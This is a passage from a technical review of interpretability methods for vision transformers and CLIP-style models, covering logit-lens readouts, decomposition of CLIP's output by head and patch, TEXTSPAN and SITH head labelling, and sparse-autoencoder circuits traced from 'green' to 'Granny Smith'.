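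The extra loss also raised Qwen's accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model reports absent objects, from 90.50% to 93.87%. No answer uses the final image tokens directly, so the loss must have helped by changing weights that the model also uses in earlier layers and for text tokens. Part of the benefit may come from the boxes, which give the model information that the yes-or-no answers in POPE's training data don't contain. Fine-tuning can therefore make image tokens readable without harming the answers, and a poor logit-lens map from a model without this fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model can't locate the object.

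### Does the readout find a concept or compute it?

Chen and colleagues' readings in CLIP could reflect what the later blocks computed instead of what the token represented, and iLens has the same problem. In iLens, the language model's later layers can also add general knowledge from training. A token that represents the Eiffel Tower could decode to "Paris" even if nothing at the chosen layer represented the city.

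The distinction also depends on what counts as present. Suppose a token contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a concept applies exactly when they are equal. Neither number alone helps predict whether the concept applies, and no weighted sum of the two separates the cases, so no direction in the token represents the concept. The token still contains all the information needed, because a small MLP can separate the cases, for example by computing $|a+b|$, which is 2 when the numbers are equal and 0 otherwise.

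Common objects seem more likely to be already present in the image tokens than to be computed by later layers. LatentLens can read many of them at the decoder's input without running any later layers, and it still works with a linear projector. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different models and LatentLens accepted looser matches. The evidence is weaker for attributes and verbs, which iLens recovers at later layers and less often.

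One way to test this would be to remove from a token everything a linear probe can use to identify, say, its colour, and then run iLens. If the colour word disappeared, the later layers were probably translating colour information that was already explicit. If the word survived, they must have derived the colour from a less direct form.

Even a concept that is clearly present may have no effect on the answer. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often a vision-language model answers wrongly although its image tokens contain the evidence for the right answer. Their probe takes the logit lens's rankings of words at every decoder layer and uses them to predict whether an attribute is present. Since a probe can guess from misleading cues, they also ran it on versions of the images in which the evidence was harder to see, for example because of blur.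 If $m$ is the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and $m_-$ is that share for the degraded images, then the share of errors with unused evidence is at least

$$1 - \frac{m}{m_-}$$

If the probe finds no evidence in 20% of the errors, and in 80% of the same errors after the images are blurred, then the evidence was present in at least 75% of the errors. This lower bound assumes that the probe detects missing evidence at least as reliably in the original images as in the blurred ones. For questions about colour, material and shape, the lower bound was 77.5% of errors for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 61.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

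Veikherman and colleagues then increased the model's attention to the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not, which suggests that the probe detects information the model can use. Repeating the experiment with iLens would show whether this also holds for concepts that only the isolated computation recovers.

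## Splitting CLIP's output by layer, attention head and patch

A concept can be readable in an image token and still have no effect on the model's answer. Gandelsman and colleagues avoided this problem in CLIP, whose final representation is a sum of everything the layers added to the class token. They split this sum into one term per layer, attention head and patch, and compared the terms with text. Every term is part of the output by construction, so only its meaning has to be determined.

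### From the class token to single terms

Apart from the starting value, the sum has one term $P m_\ell$ for each MLP and one term $P a_\ell$ for each attention layer. The attention terms divide further, by head and by token. Let $W_{VO}^{\ell,h}$ be the product of the value and output matrices of head $h$ in block $\ell$, and $A_{0i}^{\ell,h}$ the weight that the class token gives to token $i$. Then

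$$P a_\ell = \sum_h \sum_{i=0}^{N} c_{i,\ell,h}, \qquad c_{i,\ell,h} = P\,A_{0i}^{\ell,h}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\, \text{LN}(z_{\ell-1}^i)$$

Each $c_{i,\ell,h}$ is a vector in the shared image-text space. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 tokens, so each image has 98,688 such terms. Summing them over tokens gives one head's contribution, and summing them over layers and heads gives one patch's contribution.

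Suppose a model had two heads and split the image into two patches. The first head raises the match with "dog" by 0.3 through the first patch and 0.1 through the second. The second head raises it by 0.2 through the first patch and lowers it by 0.1 through the second. The heads then contribute 0.4 and 0.1, the patches contribute 0.5 and 0, and both pairs add up to 0.5.

The final layer normalisation complicates the sum because it isn't linear:

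$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Gandelsman and colleagues run the model normally, record $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the image, and treat them as constants. The normalisation then only multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number and adds a fixed vector. They fold the multiplication into $P$ and split the added vector equally among the terms.

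The terms now add up exactly to the output of that run. If a researcher removes a term, $\sigma$ keeps its old value, although the real model would compute a new one. This probably matters little, because a different $\sigma$ mostly changes the length of the final vector, and cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

### Small direct effects of MLPs and early attention

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced groups of them with their averages over the ImageNet validation set and measured zero-shot accuracy. They used three OpenCLIP models:

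| Model | Unchanged | MLP terms averaged | MLP terms and the class token's attention to itself averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.29% |

Replacing the terms of all attention layers except the last four with their averages also made little difference, but accuracy fell drastically when the last four were replaced too. Nearly everything in the final sum that distinguishes ImageNet classes therefore comes directly from the last four attention layers and the image tokens they attend to.

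The MLPs and the early attention layers can still be important. The ablation changes only the final sum and leaves their indirect effects intact, so the last four attention layers still take in image tokens shaped by all the earlier layers. Early attention between patches could well be necessary, since the image tokens of a ViT-B/32 classifier lost practically all class information when Vilas and colleagues removed it.

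### Neurons that act through later attention

In a later study, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured part of what the direct effects leave out. A neuron here is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP. If neuron $n$ of block $\ell$ has activation $p_i$ on token $i$, it adds $p_i w$ to that token, where $w$ is a fixed vector. Later attention heads can carry this addition to the class token. The neuron's second-order effect is the sum over all these routes, here without the normalisation:

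$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{\ell'>\ell}\sum_h\sum_i \big(p_i\,A_{0i}^{\ell',h}\big)\big(P\,W_{VO}^{\ell',h}\,w\big)$$

The first bracket depends on the image, while the second is a fixed vector in the shared space.

In CLIP's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers, replacing a whole layer's second-order effects with their averages did the most damage in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. So the late MLPs do matter, and attention passes on what they compute. In ViT-L/14, the damage was smaller and spread over more layers.

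Gandelsman and colleagues compared this with replacing the neurons' activations in the running model, which measures the indirect effect. For layer 9, accuracy was 29.6% without the second-order effects and 52.3% without the neurons' activity, so removing one route did more harm than removing all of them. The researchers attribute this to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for what is missing.

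Suppose the neurons add 10 to some score through attention and a later MLP subtracts 8 in response, for a total of 2. Averaging out the neurons in the running model also stops the subtraction, so the total is 0. Removing only the attention route leaves the subtraction in place, so the total is −8. The low accuracy of 29.6% may therefore come partly from later layers correcting for a contribution that has been removed, and it shouldn't count as a measure of how much the model depends on these neurons.

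Each neuron's effect was significant for less than 2% of the images and pointed in roughly the same direction every time. In layer 9, a single direction per neuron explained 48.2% of the variation in the second-order effects, compared with 11.0% for the indirect effects. Replacing each effect with its component along that direction hardly changed accuracy, so the rest of the variation mattered little for telling ImageNet classes apart.

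These directions often combined unrelated concepts. One neuron in layer 9 matched "stretch limousine", "yacht" and a suit with pinstripes, and the images on which it had the largest effects showed both cars and boats. However, approaching the original accuracy took as many as 128 texts per neuron from a pool of about 28,000, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that any one of those texts describes the neuron.

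The study tracks only effects that pass through the attention values. It would miss a neuron that influences queries or keys, such as one that makes the class token attend to the dog without adding any information about dogs itself. It would also miss a neuron that mainly switches other neurons on or off.

### Labelling heads with TEXTSPAN

Gandelsman and colleagues' first study also looked for the role of each head. A head's contribution to one image is a single vector, but its role shows only in how that vector changes from image to image. Their algorithm, TEXTSPAN, searches a large pool of descriptions for the few that best account for these changes:

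1. Collect the head's contributions to many images, along with the text vectors of all the descriptions, and project the text vectors onto the space that the contributions span.
2. Compute the dot product of every text with every contribution, and choose the text whose dot products vary most across the images.
3. Remove the direction of the chosen text from all the contributions and all the other texts.
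4. Go back to step 2 until there are enough texts.

Suppose a head's contributions to four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool holds "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.9, 0.1) and "round" at (0, 1). The dot products have a variance of 9 for "red", 7.3 for "crimson" and 1 for "round", so "red" comes first. Removing the direction of "red" from the contributions and the pool leaves contributions of (0, 1) and (0, −1) and shrinks "crimson" to (0, 0.1). The variances are now 0.01 for "crimson" and 1 for "round", so "round" comes second. Ranking by the original variances would have put "crimson" second, although it means almost the same as "red".

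Gandelsman and colleagues applied this to the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14, using 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 23 is the last.

| Layer and head | Apparent role | Three of the top five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 1 | Shape | A semicircular arch; an isosceles triangle; an oval |
| 22, 11 | Colour | A charcoal gray color; sepia-toned photograph; image with a red color |
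| 23, 10 | Counting | Image with six subjects; image with four people; an image of the number 3 |
| 21, 11 | Location | Photo captured in the Arizona desert; picture taken in Cyprus; photo taken in Seoul |
| 21, 4 | None | An image with dogs; a picture of a bridge; a photo with the letter R |

Some of these lists are very uniform, which may be partly because of the pool of descriptions. After a first round, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the kinds they had noticed, such as colours and letters. A head that responds to colour among other things is more likely to get five colour descriptions if the pool contains many of them. The names of the roles are also human summaries. The "counting" head's list, for example, mixes numbers of people with written numbers, which are quite different things to recognise.

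As a check, they replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto 60 of its texts, and replaced the model's other terms with their averages. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. This small drop is weak evidence that the texts fit the heads. A head in ViT-L/14 computes only 64 numbers per token before the output matrix maps them to a longer vector, so its contributions vary in only about 64 directions, and any 60 independent texts would keep most of them. Better evidence is that the chosen texts gave higher accuracy than random vectors at every number of texts from 10 to 60, so they fit the heads' main directions better than chance.

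### Removing the heads that encode the background

If a head really encodes location, removing it should make the model rely less on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes waterbirds and landbirds onto photographs of water and land. CLIP often mistakes a landbird over water for a waterbird. They went through the TEXTSPAN labels by hand, picked the heads for geographical location and type of place, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. These are the results for ViT-L/14:

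| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Landbirds on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

The two groups with a misleading background improved a great deal and the other two hardly changed, as one would expect if the heads carried information about the background but little about the bird. As a control, Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads in each of five trials, and the best trial raised the worst group's accuracy to 57.7%. Choosing heads by their labels therefore works better than choosing them at random, although chance accounts for some of the gain.

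The results for the other models are less convincing. In ViT-B/16, accuracy for the worst group rose from 45.6% to 57.5%, only about five points more than with the best random choice of heads. In ViT-H/14, it rose from 37.2% to 43.3%, but accuracy for waterbirds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. Evidently, either the heads removed from that model also carried information about the bird, or the background helped to identify it.

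### Maps of what each patch contributes

Adding up the terms by patch instead of by head gives a map with one value per patch. The value for patch $i$ and text $t$ is the dot product of $M_{\text{text}}(t)$ with the sum of what attention adds to the class token from position $i$, over all layers and heads. Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average map over all the ImageNet class names to remove what every text has in common, then applied a threshold to separate the object from the background.

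They tested the maps on 4,276 ImageNet images with object outlines:

| Method | Pixels correct | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 65.67% | 43.83 |
| Chefer and colleagues' attribution method (2021) | 69.21% | 47.47 |
| Contributions of the patches | 75.21% | 54.50 |

The task is to separate one known object from its background, so the scores don't measure the ability to tell many classes apart. They show that, as in Schaffer and colleagues' toy classifier, contributions point to the object in a model family whose patch readouts point away from it.

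The attention weights alone do fairly well at localisation, which suggests that much of it comes from which patches the class token attends to. The contributions also reflect the information it takes from those patches.

This kind of map can still mislead about where information came from. If a grass token picked up information about a dog from a neighbouring token in an earlier layer, the map attributes that information to the grass patch.

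The neuron study obtained slightly better outlines by averaging, on each patch, the activations of the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B/32 whose directions best matched the class name. This labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly with an mIoU of 59.0, compared with 76.5% and 58.1 for the patch contributions in the same comparison. In the example images, the neuron maps covered more of the object, while the contributions were concentrated on its most distinctive parts. This may be because a dog's face, for example, is enough to identify it, so the class token attends little to its back.

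### Models without a text encoder

An ordinary classifier or a self-supervised model such as DINOv2 has no text encoder to compare its terms with. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, solved this in two steps. First, their program automatically splits the output into contributions. It follows the computation backwards and divides every linear step into its summands until it reaches a nonlinear step. It can therefore handle architectures with pooling or windowed attention, which would otherwise each need a separate derivation.

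The second step learns a linear map $f_i$ for each component, so that the mapped contributions $f_i(c_i)$ add up to something close to CLIP's representation $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ of the same image:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I\rVert_F$$

The second term keeps each map close to a rotation or reflection. Without it, a map could stretch a small colour signal and shrink a large shape signal, and the component would appear to encode colour.

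The translation can be checked on the classifier DeiT, because its own class matrix can label components without CLIP. On average, 18.5% of the top ten labels that a component received through CLIP matched those from the class matrix. With a single map for all components, 8% matched. Ten random labels out of 1,000 would match about 1% of the time, so the translation preserves some information, but most of the exact labels change. Labels for individual components in these models therefore deserve less trust than those in CLIP.

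Balasubramanian and colleagues also replaced the layers' direct contributions with their averages, one after another, starting from the last layer. In CLIP and DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy dropped to zero after only a few layers. In the four models trained on ImageNet (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers' contributions had been replaced. So the concentration of direct effects in the last few layers is not a general property of vision transformers. It may depend on the training data, though the models also differ in architecture and training task.

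Roles were also more spread out, with many components encoding the same property. In Swin and MaxViT, single components responded weakly to any property, but combinations of them responded strongly. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore gave every component a score for every property instead of one label. To score components for "location", they took texts such as "beach", "forest" and "desert", projected the vectors of each component and of the whole representation onto the space these texts span, and calculated how closely the two projections matched across images.

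Averaging out the ten components most strongly linked to location, relative to other properties, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in all six models. The gain was largest in CLIP, from 50.7% to 74.4%, and smaller in DeiT (73.3% to 81.5%) and DINOv2 (96.7% to 97.8%), which started higher.

### Reweighting the main directions of each head

A head may also have several roles, or one role that accounts for only part of its output. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, examined the principal components of each head, which are the directions along which its output varies most. They showed that TEXTSPAN is nearly the same as an established signal-processing algorithm, Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit. They then labelled only the first principal component of each head and compared the labels with TEXTSPAN's.

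For the head that responds to letters, the two sets of labels were almost identical, with a similarity nearly five standard deviations above average. For a head with vaguer "scenery" labels, the similarity was no higher than average. In late layers, the first component accounts for only about 10% of a head's variation. A head's clear role can therefore be a small part of what it does, which may be why removing whole heads sometimes does more harm than it should.

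Basile and colleagues also compared the heads' principal components on ImageNet with those on 13 other image datasets. Heads in early layers had nearly the same components on all of them. In the late layers, only a few heads stood out on each dataset, and their roles tended to fit the dataset. The "counting" head stood out on handwritten digits and house numbers, which supports the suspicion that it responds to written numbers at least as much as to quantities.

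They then kept only 5% of the heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L, about 19 out of 384, and set everything else in the final sum to zero. These are average accuracies over ten datasets:

| What remains in the final sum | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 70% |
| All attention heads | 62% |
| 5% of heads, at random | 33% |
| 5% of heads, those that follow the full output most closely | 71% |
| 5% of heads, those that classify best on labelled images | 73% |
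| All heads, each with a learned weight | 84% |

A few heads can evidently provide most of the model's accuracy. But their small lead over the full model depends on one dataset, handwritten digits, where the heads that follow the output reached 74% and the full model 54%. Without that dataset, the averages would be about 70% for the heads and 71% for the full model.

The second row also qualifies the finding that the MLPs have a small direct effect. Replacing their terms with averages lowered ViT-L/14's ImageNet score by about one point, whereas deleting everything except the heads lowered the score by eight points here. The datasets differ, but a likely reason for the larger drop is that the MLPs add much the same vector to every image, and deleting their terms removes this vector while averaging preserves it.

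The method that gives the paper its name, ResiDual, goes inside the heads. It writes each component's output $X$ in terms of its principal components $\Phi$, multiplies each by a learned weight $\lambda_k$, and adds the results up again:

$$X' = \Phi^{-1}\,\text{diag}(\lambda)\,\Phi\,(X-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the component's average output. Training these weights on labelled images raised the average accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-L from 70% to 92%. A version restricted to the heads' main directions reached 91% with about 13,000 weights, as did an ordinary linear layer on the final output with 590,000. On house numbers, ResiDual reached 86% and the linear layer only 75%, so the sum seems to mix up some information that the separate heads still keep apart.

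This is better evidence of what information the heads contain than of how CLIP uses it, because the learned weights, like a probe, can amplify a signal that has little influence in the original model.

### Labels from the weights alone

TEXTSPAN's labels depend on the images, since a head's output can't vary with snow in a dataset without snow. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid this by labelling the matrix $W_{VO}$ itself. Their method, SITH, applies a singular value decomposition,

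$$W_{VO} = U\Sigma V^\top$$

which splits the matrix into pairs of directions. With tokens as row vectors, as in their notation, the head reads along a column of $U$, multiplies by a number from the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$, and writes along the matching column of $V$. Each head of ViT-L/14 has 64 such pairs. SITH projects the writing directions into the shared space and describes each as a sum of a few concepts with positive weights.

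SITH selects concepts based on how well they fit the part of the vector still unexplained and how closely they resemble the concepts already chosen. The second criterion partly explains why the lists are easy to read. It could also lead SITH to list only five kinds of boat for a direction that represents both yachts and limousines.

Agreement with TEXTSPAN is better evidence, because that method uses different data and a different vocabulary. In the head that TEXTSPAN links to seasons, SITH's terms for the leading direction include "late december" and "winterwear". In the head for geographical locations, the terms for one direction include "sandiego" and "southern california". In a head whose TEXTSPAN labels include "a pair of subjects", the terms for the leading direction include "two girls" and "comedy duos". Gentile and colleagues chose these examples, so they don't show how often the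 two methods agree.

The finer division also allows finer edits. Gentile and colleagues had a language model pick the directions related to backgrounds and set their singular values to zero. On Waterbirds, this raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%, while zeroing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. Zeroing the whole heads that TEXTSPAN had identified gave 68.0%. Gandelsman and colleagues' original edit, which used averages instead of zeros, had reached 72.9%, so a good replacement value helped more than editing single directions. However, computing averages requires a set of images, and SITH is meant to work without one.

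Another use is comparing weights before and after training. When Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets or birds, the heads' writing directions stayed almost the same. The small changes mostly had labels that matched the subject of the training data, such as "alpine flowers" after training on flowers.

A head's weights show what it can write, but not how often it does. A direction with a large singular value may rarely matter if few tokens contain what the head reads, or if the class token doesn't attend to them. SITH leaves out the query and key matrices that determine this attention.

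### Decoding heads into pictures

These labels are all words, and much of what an image encoder represents has no short description. "An image with dogs" leaves out the dog's pose, its markings and the light. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) therefore turn a head's contribution into a picture using Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator that can take the output of a CLIP encoder, ViT-bigG/14, as its input.

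An existing method, the Diffusion Lens, passes a vector from the middle of a network directly to the generator. Applied to the residual stream, it produced pictures that began to resemble the input at around layer 30 of 48. Applied to single heads, it mostly produced pictures that resembled one another and had little to do with the input, probably because one head's output is very different from the complete vectors the generator normally receives.

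Takatsuki and colleagues' Diffusion Steering Lens starts instead from a complete run on an image of random noise. If $x$ is the head's output for the real image and $x^*$ its output for the noise, the method replaces $x^*$ with

$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + 100\,(x - x^*)$$

All later heads and MLPs keep the outputs they had for the noise, so the final vector differs from the noise's final vector only by the head's direct effect. The factor of 100 makes this effect large enough to see.

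Takatsuki and colleagues tested the pictures by removing heads from the running model. Removing a head tended to change the output more if its picture resembled the input, although removing some of these heads made little difference, perhaps because of self-repair. The relationship was weaker with the Diffusion Lens.

In a second test, they pasted an object such as a flower onto photographs and asked a vision-language model which heads' pictures clearly showed that object. Removing those heads moved CLIP's output back towards its output for the original photograph. The shift was larger than when they removed the same number of other heads from the same layers, and nearly as large as when they removed heads that a search had picked by their measured effect on the output. So the pictures can be used to find at least some of the heads that carry information about a given object.

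The experiments used only eight ImageNet photographs. They test whether a picture shows the right object, which a text label could also identify, but not whether its finer details are right. An image generator adds plausible detail whatever input it receives, so a dog's markings may come from Kandinsky rather than the head. Decoding the same head from several random starting points would help separate the two, since details that the head specifies should recur.

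## Tracing features from layer to layer

Most of the methods so far describe a vector by matching it with words or class labels. With such methods, a concept may seem to appear late only because it can't be decoded from earlier layers with the output map. Another approach is to first find recurring patterns within each layer and then determine what they respond to. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues did this throughout three vision transformers, then estimated which patterns in one layer contribute to which patterns in the next.

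### Sparse features in place of raw vectors

Kim and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. It rewrites a token's vector $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b + \epsilon$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores every feature in a large dictionary, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, $b$ is a learned offset, and the error term $\epsilon$ is the part of the patch's vector that the features do not reproduce. If a patch has the vector (2, 3, 0.2) and the dictionary contains "green" at (1, 0, 0) and "round" at (0, 1, 0), the patch becomes 2 × green + 3 × round, with an error of (0, 0, 0.2).

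The three models were a ViT-B/16 classifier, CLIP's ViT-B/16 and DINOv2. Kim and colleagues accepted only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. The autoencoders are trained without labels or text, so their features have no names, and the model itself may not use these features. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues warn in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) that such features can differ between training runs, split into several related features or mix different things.

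### What people saw at each depth

To interpret the features, people looked at the patches and images that activated each one most. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-specialists found that, at every layer, features were much easier to interpret than single neurons. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, such as those for the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

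Kim and colleagues then labelled 200 features per layer in each model, about 6,600 in total. Colours and lines were common in the early layers, and objects and other high-level concepts became more common in later layers. One feature in layer 0 responded to an L-shaped corner only if the corner fitted inside a single patch. Attention in the first block could have combined two halves of a corner from neighbouring patches, but it evidently didn't do so for this feature. A feature in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

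Other features encoded position. In the early layers they responded to particular rows, columns or patches, and deeper in the network to broader areas. The second layer also contained curve detectors, which Kim and colleagues tested on artificial images of curves at different angles. Each detector responded most strongly to a particular angle, and together they covered all angles. These tests are stronger evidence than a label based on photographs, where a curve usually comes with a particular colour, texture or object.

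The labels for late features are not fully independent of the output map, because the displays used for labelling also showed class labels and the result of a logit lens, which Kim and colleagues found especially informative for late layers. Someone who sees "Granny Smith" next to green patches is more likely to call the feature an object than a colour.

### Labels for single neurons

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) automated the labelling and applied it to neurons, using an existing method called CLIP-Dissect. It compared four models with the same 12-block architecture: an ordinary classifier, CLIP, DINOv2, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. In each block, it labelled the MLP's 768 output neurons.

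The method runs 113,305 images through the model and finds the set $B_k$ of images that activate neuron $k$ most. CLIP then estimates how well each image fits each of 20,000 common English words. The neuron's label is the word $c$ with the highest value of

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[p(c \mid B_k)\big] - \lambda \log p(c)$$

The first term rewards words that fit the neuron's images, and the second penalises words that fit images in general. The method therefore still uses CLIP's text space, but only to describe whole images, without projecting tokens into it.

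Dorszewski and colleagues kept the neurons whose score was above the average for their layer, which left roughly 310 to 330 per layer. They sorted the labels into categories, of which these four matter most here:

| Category | Different words used as labels | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 45 | largest category | declining | almost absent |
| Textures and materials | 74 | common | common, almost half of MAE's neurons | less common |
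| Objects and machines | 449 | rare | increasing | common |
| Natural elements and organisms | 254 | rare | increasing | common |

The number of different labels per layer also rose, from fewer than 100 in the early layers to about twice as many in the late ones. In the classifier's first layer, 19 neurons had the label "green". ResNet-50 showed much the same order of categories. This order is less surprising in a ResNet because its early layers combine information only within small areas of the image, whereas a vision transformer can combine distant patches from the first block.

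The method probably exaggerates these trends. Only 45 colour words appeared as labels, so a layer full of colour neurons can't have many different labels, however finely the neurons distinguish shades. CLIP-Dissect also uses whole images to label neurons, and Kim and colleagues found that whole images are often uninformative for early features, which may respond to a single patch. It could easily label a corner detector with a property that fills the picture, such as its colour. But people who looked at individual patches also found simple features early and objects late, so the general order doesn't depend on this method.

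The order depends on training as well as architecture. After Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the transformers to classify blood cells, more neurons had labels for colours and textures and fewer had labels for objects and organisms.

### Order of appearance and composition

It is tempting to conclude that a network builds its complex features from the simple ones that come before them. But suppose a network represents "red" and "ladder" at layer 3 and "fire engine" at layer 9. It might compute

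$$\text{fire engine} = \max(0,\; \text{red} + \text{ladder} - 1)$$

or it might recognise fire engines from ladders and wheels and ignore their colour. In both cases, labelling the layers would show "red" first and "fire engine" later. Only an intervention can tell the two apart: setting "red" to zero at layer 3 would weaken "fire engine" in the first network and leave it unchanged in the second.

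Dorszewski and colleagues didn't disable or change any neurons, so their results show the order in which concepts appear across layers, but not whether later concepts are built from earlier ones. They suggest that complex concepts may need the nonlinear steps that come with depth, which is plausible, but the labels alone aren't enough to confirm it.

The depth of a feature can also change during training. Järve and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the class token at many combinations of layer and epoch. The layer where a feature was easiest to detect shifted mostly early in training, and more often to a shallower layer than to a deeper one. A feature's layer is therefore an unreliable guide to how many steps the network needs to compute it. These results are correlational too, because the study treats features as the same if they rank the images similarly. If nearly every cow in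 a dataset stands on grass, the study could treat a grass feature and a cow feature as the same.

### Estimating the connections

Kim and colleagues went beyond order by linking the features in a graph, the residual replacement model. Each node is a feature or an error term, and each edge joins two nodes in successive layers. For an upstream feature $u$ and a downstream feature $d$, the importance of the edge is

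$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\;\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\;(u - u')$$

Here $m$ is the score of the target class minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose "green" has an activation of 3 and a median of 1, each unit of "green" adds 0.5 to "Granny Smith", and each unit of "Granny Smith" adds 2 to the class score. The edge then has an importance of (3 − 1) × 0.5 × 2 = 2.

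To extract a circuit, they pick the $k$ most important features in the last layer, then the $k$ features in the layer before it that have the strongest edges to those, and so on back to the first layer.

An edge is an estimate based on slopes, so it can't distinguish a feature that needs both inputs from one that just adds them. Suppose "green" and "round" both have an activation of 1 and a median of 0. The rules $d = \text{green} + \text{round}$ and $d = \max(0, \text{green} + \text{round} - 1)$ then give the edges from "green" and "round" the same importance. But a green leaf that isn't round would half activate $d$ under the first rule and not activate it at all under the second. The calculation has another term for interactions between features, but Kim and colleagues leave it out of their main analysis.

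Nor do the edges distinguish attention from MLPs. Between two successive layers lies a whole block, and the slope $\partial d/\partial u$ combines the residual connection, the attention layer and the MLP. The method also adds up the effects of every token $i$ on every token $j$:

$$I(u \to d) = \sum_i \sum_j I(u_i \to d_j)$$

The terms with $i \neq j$ must involve attention, whereas the terms with $i = j$ could come from any part of the block. Adding up the two groups separately would show how much of each link must involve attention. Kim and colleagues calculate the sum all at once, which is about 200 times faster. They acknowledge that their method captures the roles of attention and MLPs only indirectly.

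### How faithful the circuits are

Kim and colleagues tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images by replacing features with their median activations. Faithfulness is the share of the class score that remains when only the circuit $C$ is left of the full graph $G$:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is a circuit without any features. They also measured how much of the score disappears when they remove the circuit and keep everything else. Their third measure, which they call causality, is how much the circuit's later features weaken when they remove its features from an earlier layer.

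| Measure | Circuit | Classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | selected | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| | random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Score lost without the circuit | selected | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| | random | 78.1% | 90.1% | 84.4% |
| Causality | selected | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| | random | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

The selected features clearly matter more than random ones. However, each number summarises circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, so the 94.1% faithfulness doesn't apply to the small circuits in the paper's diagrams, which have three features per layer. The second measure is also a weak test, because removing random features eliminates most of the score too.

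Of the three measures, only causality tests the links inside the circuit, and it does so by intervening instead of estimating slopes. It shows that later features depend on earlier ones, but this dependence includes features that merely persist from one layer to the next. If removing "green" at layer 2 weakens "green" at layer 3, the measure rises even though the network has built nothing new. Evidence that the network combines features into new ones would have to come from pairs of different features, such as the effect of "round shape" on "round fruit", and the average doesn't show these effects separately.

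A circuit can also predict the output well without having stronger internal links. Kim and colleagues reimplemented an earlier method for convolutional networks and applied it to the same features. The earlier method's causality was as high or slightly higher (57.2%, 54.8% and 55.1%), but its faithfulness was only 56.3%, 41.3% and 36.7%.

### From green to Granny Smith

The paper's main example is the classifier's circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith, a green apple. Features for green dominate from layer 0 to layer 5. A feature for round shapes appears by layer 6 and one for round fruit by layer 8. A feature that responds only to Granny Smiths appears at layer 9 and persists to the end of the circuit at layer 10. Kim and colleagues describe this last feature as combining colour and shape.

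In an appendix, Kim and colleagues checked whether the strongest edges join features with similar directions. If they do, the residual connection may simply have carried the feature forward.

| Layers | What the circuit shows | What the check found | Attention or MLP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | green features | the error term plays a large part | merged |
| 1 to 3 | green continues | strongest edges join similar features | possibly neither |
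| 3 to 4 | green continues | two features contribute about equally to a third | merged |
| 4 to 8 | round shape, then round fruit | strongest edges join similar features | merged |
| 8 to 9 | Granny Smith appears | the error term plays a large part | merged |
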